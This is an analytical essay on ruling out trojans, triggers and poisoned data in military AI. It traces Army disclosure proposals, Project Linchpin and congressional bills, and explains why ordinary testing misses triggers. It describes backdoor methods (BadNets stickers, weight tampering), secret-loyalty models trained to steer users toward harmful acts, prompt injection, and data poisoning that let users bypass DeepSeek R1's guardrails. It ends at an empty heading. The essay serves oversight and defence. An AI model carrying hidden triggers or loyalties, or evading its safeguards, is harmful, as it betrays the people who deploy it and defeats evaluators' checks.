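# Model transparency as a requirement for ruling out trojans, triggers and poisoned data in high-consequence AI systems

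## What the Army wants to rule out, and the argument for transparency

In May 2023 Young Bang, then the US Army's second-ranking acquisition official, told AI companies at a meeting in Philadelphia that the Army wanted to know which datasets and parameters they had used to build their AI. The aim was to have no risk of "Trojan triggers or poisoned data sets, prompting unintentional outcomes", according to *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. A trojan, which many researchers call a "backdoor", is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in an AI model and that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. An army that buys such a model can run acceptance tests, find nothing wrong, and learn of the fault only when an enemy produces the trigger.

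To address this, Bang wanted an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data, software and sometimes hardware that went into an AI system. The Army later proposed a shorter "summary card" instead. Lawmakers have since taken up the demand, and a bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

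The word "prompting" in Bang's sentence can be read in two ways. In AFCEA's version it means "causing", so the poisoned data bring about the unintended outcomes. *US Army may ask defense industry to disclose AI algorithms* (Demarest, 2023) has Bang listing "Trojans, triggers, poison data sets, or prompting of unintentional outcomes", which makes prompting a separate item. A reader used to chatbots will take that as a worry about what users can get out of a model with cleverly worded prompts. The two readings call for different remedies, because a clever prompt works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

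### How a model gets its behaviour

A conventional program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote and another programmer can read. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long fixed calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how this works for an image classifier. The image goes in as a row of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple fixed function to the result. The last layer gives a probability for each category, and the most probable category is the network's answer.

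Developers do not normally choose the weights themselves. They collect examples with the right answers attached (a photograph, the label "stop sign"), and an algorithm adjusts the weights over and over to shrink the gap between the network's answers and the labels. In symbols, training looks for

Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ is its label, and L measures the gap. (Large language models learn from text in much the same way, with the next piece of the text in the place of the label.) The sum runs over the training examples and nothing else. So whoever supplies the examples shapes the behaviour, and the formula leaves open how the network will treat an input unlike any of them.

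A trojan in a neural network also has no line of code for somebody to find. A rule that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs would be such a line in ordinary source code, but in a network it depends on the values of certain weights. The largest models in the US intelligence community's research programme on trojans had nine billion weights. Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons (the units that make up a layer) in their own traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. However, they found them by comparing the network's activity on pictures with and without the trigger, which requires already having the trigger.

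### Trojans, triggers and poisoned data

Gu and colleagues define a trojan for the case where a buyer specifies a network and an outside trainer returns the weights. The buyer accepts the weights if their accuracy on a private test set reaches a target, a*. The weights contain a trojan if their accuracy reaches a* but, for every input with a property P chosen by the attacker, the network gives a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. P is the trigger, which could be an image patch, a phrase or a situation.

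*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise users would notice. AFCEA quotes an article by IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, which says that military patches could serve as triggers on a battlefield. In the NIST glossary, "trojan" can also mean the trigger pattern itself. This usage is unfortunate because a buyer can have good reason to think a model contains a trojan without knowing what sets it off.

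The street-sign experiment in *BadNets* gives the definition some numbers. Gu and colleagues trained a detector to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart, using a dataset of 8,612 images, and then made three trojaned versions, each with a different sticker as its trigger: a yellow square, a bomb, a flower. The trojaned networks read between 90 and 94 percent of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures their average accuracy was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent, against 90.0 for the honest network. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They took the note off again.)

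On speed-limit signs alone, the network with the bomb trigger scored 76.3 percent, while a clean network scored 88.3 percent. A buyer could have noticed the gap by comparing the two, but a buyer who has outsourced the training ordinarily has no clean network for comparison. Adapting the model to a new task does not remove the trojan either. When the researchers retrained a trojaned US network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it scored 74.9 percent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. The same trigger lowered the score of a network retrained from a clean one by only 2.5 points.

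Gu and colleagues planted these trojans by data poisoning, which NIST defines as an adversary controlling part of the training data. Data poisoning can also do harm without a trojan or a trigger. When researchers trained spam filters on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, the filters began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks of this kind usually show up in the standard performance figures, so ordinary testing detects them fairly well. Ordinary testing is much less effective against what they call targeted poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged.

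An attacker can also plant a trojan without poisoning any data. The attacker in *BadNets* may set the weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, lists tampering with the weights and tampering with the network's design as methods separate from data poisoning. After such an attack, an inspector could read every record in every training dataset and find no trace of the trojan.

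Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate direct tampering with weights as a lower priority than poisoned data because developers save snapshots of a model throughout training, and a sudden loss of quality would stand out against them. That seems right for the crude tampering they discuss, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. But a buyer usually does not have the snapshots, and a well-made trojan causes no sudden loss of quality. Banerjee and Aarne do worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it in for the real one, so they recommend cryptographic signatures on each saved version. This is a matter of provenance, the record of where a model came from and who changed it.

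Now take the stop sign again, with a different sticker and an honest network. Other researchers have computed sticker patterns that make an untampered network misread the sign. This is an adversarial example, and there is no trojan in it, since the attacker has exploited a weakness that nobody planted. From the roadside the two cases look identical. They are hard to tell apart in the laboratory too. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's test teams tried to make their models resist adversarial examples, precisely to keep the two phenomena separate, and how the detectors still raised false alarms, often over plain misclassification. (Networks also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from their data by accident, and the programme called these natural trojans.)

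The counterpart in text is a malicious prompt to a clean language model, which NIST calls prompt injection. The attacker exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted source, such as the application's designer. For example, a clean model that summarises captured documents might be given one with instructions hidden in it. The attacker has not changed the training data or the weights, so even a perfect account of both would not rule out the attack. If this is what Bang meant by "prompting", a bill of materials would not exclude it.

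"Unintentional outcomes" is the loosest phrase in Bang's list, and the NIST glossary has no entry for it. Taken literally, it covers any output that neither the developer nor the buyer meant the model to produce, including honest mistakes. It names an effect, while the other terms name causes. A trojan's output is unintended only from the buyer's side, since whoever planted the trojan intended that output.

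### From biased output to secret loyalties

A sticker that makes a model mistake one sign for another is one of the simplest trojans. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else, and they place types of subversion on a scale. At the mild end is systematic bias, such as a model that consistently favours the Chinese Communist Party. They think evaluators can find this bias by asking about political topics often enough, since it is always present, although people will disagree about what counts as neutral. Simple triggers come next. Their military example is a drone that flies and fights normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage.

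Secret loyalties are at the far end of this range. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. "Loyalty" is a figure of speech for a trained disposition. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, places such models on two scales, based on how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A trojan with one password and one fixed response is lowest on both scales, while a model that treats every conversation as a possible opportunity and chooses its own methods is highest.

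Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models of this kind, near the lower end. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views pointing that way. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5 percent of similar ones that did not. A fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, worked almost every time. The looser condition was therefore less reliable, but it left no password for an inspector to find. The research agenda lists whether anyone can build the broader kind with current methods as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 could not yet scheme on an attacker's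 behalf, but expected that this might soon change.

A case from July 2025 shows why the definition is hard to apply. Users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that nobody had intended this, and that it arose from the model's information about who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because the research agenda's definition requires that someone caused the behaviour on purpose. The outputs would look the same either way. A trojan also has to be intentional, and nobody can measure intention in a set of weights. Records of who changed what, and when, are more likely to reveal it.

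### Three things called transparency

Officials and researchers use "transparency" to mean at least three things that a supplier might provide. The least demanding is documentation of the model's purpose, the datasets used to build it, and how the developer tested it. The second is black-box access, which lets an evaluator only send inputs and read outputs. The most demanding is access to the model's internals and its training data. Access to the weights and internal computations is called white-box access.

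According to DefenseScoop, which has the fullest wording of the request, Bang wanted "the observability, the traceability" of how companies developed their algorithms, the features and parameters they tested, and the datasets they used. "Parameters" is ambiguous, since engineers also use it for the weights, but parameters that a company "tested" sound more like training settings. The request as a whole seems to be mostly for documents. Bang also insisted that the Army was not after vendors' intellectual property and would not try to reverse engineer their algorithms. But documents alone would not ensure that a model had no trojans, which was the Army's aim, because a supplier who has unknowingly built on somebody else's trojaned model can fill in every line of a disclosure form truthfully.

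Querying a model gives the evaluator firmer evidence than the supplier's word, but a trojaned model by definition behaves well on inputs without the trigger. Weights and training data provide different kinds of evidence, and Banerjee and Aarne treat examining weights and auditing data as separate lines of defence. TrojAI worked from finished models because, as Reese and colleagues explain, organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of the original training data. This reasoning dates from the start of the programme. Four years before Bang's speech, Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) reported that the Army Research Office and IARPA wanted software to inspect completed models because it was impossible to secure the whole training-data pipeline.

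### The argument in steps

Bang did not lay the case out formally. Laid out, it has four premises:

1. Models that the Army buys from outside may carry hidden faults that someone planted.
2. Ordinary tests cannot exclude such faults.
3. Disclosure and inspection can exclude them.
4. Suppliers can give the necessary access at an acceptable cost.

Access should therefore be a condition of using a model in any high-consequence system, meaning one whose failure could kill people or cause severe damage, such as a system that informs targeting.

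The claim that bought-in models may carry planted faults is the easiest to defend, because it requires only that such faults be possible. Fox News reported that Bang said at a later conference that poisoned datasets and trojans are easier to deal with in a model the Army develops in an environment it controls, but that the Army wanted to adopt commercial algorithms anyway. Banerjee and Aarne put the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts at $269 million in August 2022 and $4.3 billion a year later. They also describe a 2025 attack in which a lone security researcher placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

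The likelihood of such an attack on a military supplier is harder to estimate. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list are a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from the public after release. A model that stays fixed after delivery does not have that particular weakness.

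*BadNets* supports the premise about ordinary tests by showing that some trojaned networks pass them. It doesn't show that every trojan would pass every sensible test, and a careful test might have caught the bomb-sticker network. But for the argument to hold, it is enough that some trojans pass and that a capable enemy can make that kind.

The argument for transparency rests mainly on the premise that disclosure and inspection can rule out a trojan, which is true only for some kinds of transparency. A list of datasets cannot rule out a trojan that someone wrote directly into the weights. White-box access at least gives the evaluator the material that contains the fault, if there is one. In the same speech, Bang conceded the central difficulty, which is that a bill of materials could, depending on what the Army requested, contain the ingredients for someone to "backward engineer" a vendor's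 algorithm. Suppliers therefore have the most reason to refuse the kind of access that is most likely to reveal a trojan.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion requires a separate judgement that the risk of fielding a model that might hide a trojan outweighs the benefit of having it. A commander might reasonably disagree if the model only gives advice and a human checks it.

There is also the question of what "rule out" means, and Bang's own words point both ways. In AFCEA's account he wanted to ensure "there's no risk" of trojans, and a few lines later "it's about reducing the risk". Taken strictly, ruling out a trojan means proving that no input will trigger one. Taken loosely, it means making one less probable, and the arithmetic of that is simple. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one bought-in model in a hundred carries a trojan, and that an inspection catches 80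 percent of trojans while raising a false alarm on 10 percent of clean models. The chance that a model which passes still has a trojan is then

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 450. That is a real improvement on one in a hundred, and it is not zero. It would be zero only if the inspection caught every trojan. The 80 percent is also not a fixed property of the inspection, like the accuracy of a thermometer, because the people who plant trojans can find out how evaluators look for them and choose accordingly.

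## How the Army's disclosure requirement was proposed, cut back and taken up in Congress

### Why the Army wanted disclosure

The Army could avoid part of the risk by building its own models. But its acquisition officials thought "that industry will do algorithm development better than us," as Bang told reporters in April 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*. Commercial developers lack some of the datasets that military missions need, so the Army planned to take models from industry, check that they were safe and train them further on its own data. It would still not know what a model had learned before it arrived.

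Jennifer Swanson, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, explained early in 2024 where she thought a hidden fault would do the most harm. Her speech is the subject of Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. Any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", she said, but her main concern was "those algorithms that are going to be informing battlefield decisions". Bad data, poisoned data and trojans would have much greater consequences there, and her office was spending most of its time on those uses. (She was using "poisoned" loosely, since most of the errors and prejudice on the web are not the work of an adversary.)

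Swanson thought the military could fix the problem with language models by training one on trusted, verified data inside a secure network. The Defense Department has since relied heavily on commercial models. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reports. Swanson's distinction between office chatbots and battlefield algorithms is harder to maintain now that commercial language models may be used in both settings.

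She acknowledged that the Army had asked perhaps a hundred companies how to keep updating machine-learning systems quickly and securely once soldiers were using them, and that hardly any had an answer. "How do you know that your data has not been poisoned?" she asked. She hoped research would produce some answers within a year or two.

The disclosure idea came from conventional software, where buyers increasingly ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components and libraries in a program. When a flaw is discovered in a widely used library, a buyer with these lists can look up which of its systems contain that library. An AI bill of materials would add training data and other AI-specific items to the list. It would work well for finding components already known to be bad, but less well for undiscovered trojans, because the buyer would have no warning to check against the list.

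### From bill of materials to baseball card

Industry disliked the proposal from early on. Companies feared that a bill of materials would let the Army reverse-engineer their products, and Bang had conceded in May 2023 that it might. By August, three months after the Philadelphia meeting, Bang was calling the bill of materials "critical" but acknowledged that companies might reply that the idea was "basically RIP".

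In April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army was working on a "summary card" instead of a bill of materials. He compared it to a baseball card. It would list "certain stats about the algorithm, intended usage and those types of things", according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*. The card would be less detailed than a bill of materials and less threatening to companies. Bang repeated that the Army had never meant to reverse-engineer anybody's property and only wanted "a better handle on the security risk".

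A card of this kind is useful for choosing a model, but Bang's description did not mention training data, one of the main things he had asked about in 2023. Unless he meant "those types of things" to include training data, the Army had dropped the item most relevant to data poisoning.

Reporters at the same briefing gave different accounts of whether the Army had dropped the bill of materials. Breaking Defense called it abandoned, but DefenseScoop reported that Bang's team was still meeting companies about a "potential need" to request one. Bang said the Army was working "really more" on a summary card, which sounds like a change of emphasis and is consistent with both accounts.

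### What the Army planned instead

The briefing was part of a 100-day plan to find and remove obstacles to adopting AI. Defense One's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* and AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* both date the plan's release to March 2024. Breaking Defense says officials approved it in May, which cannot be right because the plan was already in its second month in April. Bang named poisoned datasets, adversarial attacks and trojans among the obstacles. He also listed "injections" among the risks the Army hoped to reduce. So by 2024 the Army counted malicious input to a clean model as a separate problem, whatever he had meant by "prompting" a year earlier.

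Much of the Army's answer was Project Linchpin, a programme begun in 2022 to give the Army a trusted environment for developing, retraining and testing models. Bharat Patel, who led it, described it as "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process. The Army's slides, Patel and Anderson's *Project Linchpin*, show a pipeline that runs from data storage and labelling through training to validation, deployment and use. They list "Adversarial AI / Trojan management" as one item under validation, with no explanation of how it would work.

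Linchpin could give the Army access to a purchased model's weights, which a bill of materials would not have done. If the Army retrains the model on its own computers, it must have the weights there, and its testers could examine them. They would not have this access if the supplier kept the weights and did the retraining remotely.

The environment protects models from new faults better than it removes old ones. The Army intended to retrain or validate models from outside. Patel expected a good deal of retraining, since a vision model that works in Europe will not work unchanged in the Pacific ("The trees are different"). But retraining does not reliably remove a trojan. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a trojan survived when a model trained on American road signs was retrained on Swedish ones. The Army would be doing something quite similar if it adapted a trojaned model from one theatre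 to another.

The first programme that officials wanted to supply through Linchpin was TITAN, a ground station that gathers sensor data to help soldiers find targets. It is the kind of high-consequence system Swanson had in mind. Colonel Chris Anderson, whose office managed TITAN, later said that its requirements had called for AI to reduce analysts' workload but that he had had no mechanism for acquiring any, a gap that led to Linchpin.

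The early spending on vetting tools was small. In autumn 2023 Linchpin gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the software company Red Hat two contracts, worth at most $2 million together, to develop tools for "Traceability, Observability, Replaceability, and Consumability", the first two of which Bang had asked industry for in Philadelphia. Linchpin's staff also met more than 250 companies, according to DefenseScoop, or more than 450, according to Breaking Defense.

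In April 2024 Bang called the Army's plan for managing risk "a layered risk reduction or risk framework". By July it was named the AI Layered Defense Framework, and the Army was asking companies to comment on a first version. Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* describes it as an inverted pyramid that sorts models into high, medium and low risk, based on how the Army uses a model and how much work it might take to secure it. Officials had identified about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls to reduce them. The Army would accept more risk at the top of the pyramid and less towards the bottom, where it would apply more controls. Commanders would then decide whether a model could go into a weapon system or needed further controls first.

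The framework no longer aims for the "no risk" that Bang hoped for in 2023. It assumes that some risk will remain and assigns someone to accept it. That is sensible for an army, but it requires at least a rough idea of how likely a trojan is and how many trojans each control would catch, and neither can be estimated from a count of 60 controls.

In August 2024 the Army moved on to a 500-day plan with two new efforts. "Counter AI" covered enemies' use of AI and the protection of the Army's own algorithms from attack, while "Break AI" covered testing. Bang told a conference in Georgia that the Army could not test increasingly general AI the way it tested deterministic models, whose outputs are predictable, and that it needed industry's help. He asked how to test something when the testers do not know how it will behave. He was talking about the unpredictability of advanced models in general,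 but a trojan makes testing harder still, because someone has chosen the behaviour so that testers will not find it.

The Army Cyber Institute at West Point had begun to help Linchpin with red-teaming, in which experts play the enemy to find weaknesses. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who led the institute's work on data, listed three likely kinds of attack: manipulating a system to change its output, poisoning its training data, and stealing the model. An enemy who shoots down a drone, for example, can try to reverse-engineer the model on board. Bastian's team was developing PROTECT, a platform on which users simulate attacks on their own models and data and receive a report on the weaknesses.

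Bastian told AFCEA that the ability to assess every kind of system comprehensively, and to train people to do it, "does not yet exist at scale". The Army office that normally does red-teaming had never done it from what he called "a counter-AI perspective", and he thought the necessary capabilities might take another couple of years. The Army had therefore dropped its request for detailed disclosure before it had the testing capacity meant to compensate for the lost information.

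In January 2026, the Army also awarded a contract worth about $6.3 million for a prototype called GUARD (Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense). The research organisation Battelle is to build software that turns an AI system's policies and behaviours into a graph of inputs, actions and events. Analysts can then look for unexpected behaviour before, during and after field tests, and draw up a "risk profile" of the system. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* notes that the sum is small and that the Pentagon AI office's web page on "AI assurance" still read "coming soon".

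GUARD's stated target is unpredictable behaviour, whether or not anyone planted it. A graph drawn from field tests would show a trojan's behaviour only if the trigger appeared during those tests. The project also draws on methods for explaining the inner workings of neural networks, and these would be more promising for finding trojans if the Army has white-box access to the models it profiles.

In October 2025 Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, who had recently taken over the Army's intelligence and electronic warfare programmes, said that Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as AI and machine-learning tools. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army would also fold the project into its next-generation command network. Chaney did not expect the Army to abandon the capability.

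### What the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires

Congress took up the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on the security of military AI. They apply to the whole Defense Department, whereas Bang's proposal covered only the Army.

Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for the department's AI. The policy must cover threats including model tampering, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which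 would include trojans. But the section does not define an audit or give auditors a right to see any particular part of a model.

Section 1513 deals with suppliers. As set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a security framework that covers, among other things, "data poisoning risks" in the supply chain and "adversarial tampering" with AI systems. The Secretary must then amend the department's procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework's best practices. This applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department. (A summary by the Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), places data poisoning under section 1512, but the words are in section 1513.)

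Section 1513 defines the technology it covers broadly. The definition includes a system's source code, its weights, the data used to develop it, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. An evaluator looking for a trojan would want all of these. But the section lists them so that contractors will secure them, and a contractor could comply by keeping the weights from everyone outside the company, including the Army's evaluators.

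Security of this kind helps somewhat against trojans. Controlling who can reach the training data and weights makes it harder for a spy or a dishonest employee to plant one. Protecting the evaluation software helps because an attacker who knows the tests can build a trojan to pass them. But these measures do not help with a trojan that is already in the model when the protection starts.

The section leaves the Secretary considerable discretion. The framework must put the most capable AI systems first, and its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Requirements must also be narrowly tailored, and the Secretary must weigh their benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The regulations could conceivably require contractors to document their data as a safeguard against poisoning, but the statute does not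 require this, and a supplier could object by citing the instruction to consider those drawbacks.

Counting from enactment, the policy under section 1512 and an update to Congress on section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026. A wider report, due on 31 August, was to assess the department's AI security practices, identify gaps and recommend changes. The report and the update go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the Secretary to publish them, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that the department had missed a deadline.

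Another provision of the same act comes closer to the question of testing. Section 1533 directs the Secretary to set up a team that will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing procedures and security requirements. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, at least, nothing specifies how much access to a model the assessors should get. (Section 1532 takes another approach and bans AI from certain companies and countries.)

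### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Janelle Bynum, a Democrat from Oregon, revived the bill of materials in a proposed amendment to the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Bynum, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Her version was much stronger than any the Army had proposed. It would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". This would cover software, data and hardware, including the origin of each training dataset and a record of who had changed what. The contractor would have to be able to supply an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

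Suppose researchers find that someone has poisoned a public dataset. Under the 48-hour rule, the department could ask its contractors for current lists and, because the lists must be machine-readable, quickly search them for systems trained on that dataset. The amendment calls for lists detailed enough to assess such discoveries, including new vulnerabilities and "integrity concerns" about models or data. Someone would still have to discover the poisoning by other means, and contractors would not have to hand over the model weights or the data.

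The text also covers much more than high-consequence systems. It has no minimum contract value, waiver or exemption for trade secrets, so a company that used AI to schedule deliveries to a base would need a bill of materials, as would a maker of targeting software. To guard against leaks, Bynum's text would require the department to issue guidance on storing the documents in central repositories with strict access controls. That might reassure a company worried about thieves or competitors, but it would do less for one worried about reverse engineering by the Army, which was the original complaint.

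Bynum's amendment appears not to have reached a vote. In the House, a "rule" is a resolution that determines which amendments members can offer to a bill. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) records that members rejected the first rule for the defence bill on 30 June by 224 votes to 198. On 21 July they agreed, by 214 to 211, to a second rule that allowed only amendments the Rules Committee had selected. The floor list in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* is mostly alphabetical by sponsor and goes straight from Burlison to Calvert. This suggests that the committee did not select Bynum's amendment, though her proposal might have survived in some other form. The House passed the bill that week, as the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced on 23 July.

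In May the House subcommittee on cyber and innovation instead proposed that the House's defence bill include a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, with protection for people who disclose them. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind but many of its details as vague. The full House adopted by voice vote an amendment from André Carson of Indiana that would require the department to publish, where practicable, an unclassified summary of each half-yearly report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The summaries would inform the public about policy but would not give an evaluator anything to test.

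Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a broader bill on military AI on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Its central principle is that AI may support human judgement but not replace it in "high-consequence decisions". Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists nuclear targeting, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and certain cyber operations among these. A human decision-maker is some protection against a trojan whose output looks absurd, but less against one that makes a plausible but wrong recommendation, since the person has no particular reason to reject it.

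Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, then proposed the bill that comes closest to asking suppliers about the people who could plant a trojan. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent described in October 2026, would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. Within 180 days the Secretary of Defense would have to issue regulations requiring those companies to report:

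- their security practices, and who has access to their models' weights and training
- any unauthorised access to, theft of or sabotage of their data or models
- occasions when a model evaded its safeguards, acted autonomously without a prompt or otherwise behaved in a worrying way.

Companies would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

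These reports would help show who had the opportunity to change a model, which can't be determined from the weights alone. But under the bill, companies would mostly report what they already know, so a company that had not noticed a trojan could keep certifying in good faith every 90 days.

The $100 million threshold also might exclude a small company that supplies a single algorithm for recognising targets, although Swanson had considered such algorithms the greater danger. It would mainly cover the large suppliers of general-purpose models, whose contracts can reach $200 million. Bynum's amendment is too broad, because it would treat every contract that involves AI alike. The Army's layered framework at least tries to base its requirements on how much harm a faulty model could do, which neither proposal does.

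The senators were more concerned about espionage in AI companies than about trojans. Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needed "visibility" to stop insider threats, and in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* he mentioned Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. In the same piece, he said he had worked on the reporting requirement in the defence bill, so it may not need to pass as a separate bill. A related House proposal, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), called for voluntary guidance to AI contractors on reducing insider threats.

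By mid-October the full House had passed the defence bill for fiscal 2027, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Each chamber released a new text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two had not yet settled all their disagreements. The House text (Rogers, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) includes a pilot programme on automated tools for managing the data security of AI systems. Because the bill was not yet law, the requirements of the previous year's act remained in place. That act requires the Secretary of Defense to make contractors protect their weights and training data, but gives the Army no right to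 inspect either.

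## Why passing ordinary tests does not rule out a trigger

Without a right to inspect a model's weights or training data, Army evaluators have to judge it mainly by how it behaves in tests. The US military has long tested weapons this way, and its methods find many faults, but they are much less effective at finding trojans.

### How the military tests an AI model

Testing normally has two stages. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers check whether a system meets its specifications while it is still being built. In operational testing, military users try it under realistic mission conditions.

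The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how developers usually test a machine-learning model. They set aside part of their data, typically 10 to 30 percent, and never train on it. They then run the finished model on this held-out data and compare its answers with the correct ones. The model passes if its score meets the requirement, such as a minimum share of vehicles correctly identified.

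Held-out data are a good check on whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. But they are supposed to resemble the training data statistically, and they usually come from the same pool. If an attacker has put wrongly labelled pictures into that pool, some may end up in the held-out data, where the attacker's wrong answer counts as correct. The guidebook suggests that outside testers get their own test set, but this too may come from the developer's held-out data. The Army could avoid the false labels by collecting and labelling its own test set, but that set would probably not contain the trigger.

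Operational trials can also miss a trigger. Soldiers can test a system in rain and dust while other soldiers play the enemy, but none of them knows which marking or phrase the real enemy has chosen. A trojaned network by definition reaches the buyer's target accuracy, so the buyer should expect a competent attacker's network to pass.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 10,000 independent tests that represent normal use well. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

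(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

If a system passes about 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

However, p is an average over the kinds of input that the testers used, which may include almost no triggered inputs. Suppose (again with an invented number) that one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger. Then 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one triggered input. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, the chance is zero, however many tests the Army runs. On the battlefield, the enemy decides how often the trigger appears and could paint it on every vehicle in a column.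 The model could then fail almost every time, even though the test result was correct for the kinds of input the testers used.

Testers have a related problem with models that nobody has tampered with. They can measure an aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate how it will behave at others, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and they know from physics where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that standard statistical test designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a model is, and that a model can do well on a handful of test cases by luck. An attacker who plants a trojan chooses where the model will fail, so a trojaned model does not need luck to pass.

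### Why testers cannot try every trigger

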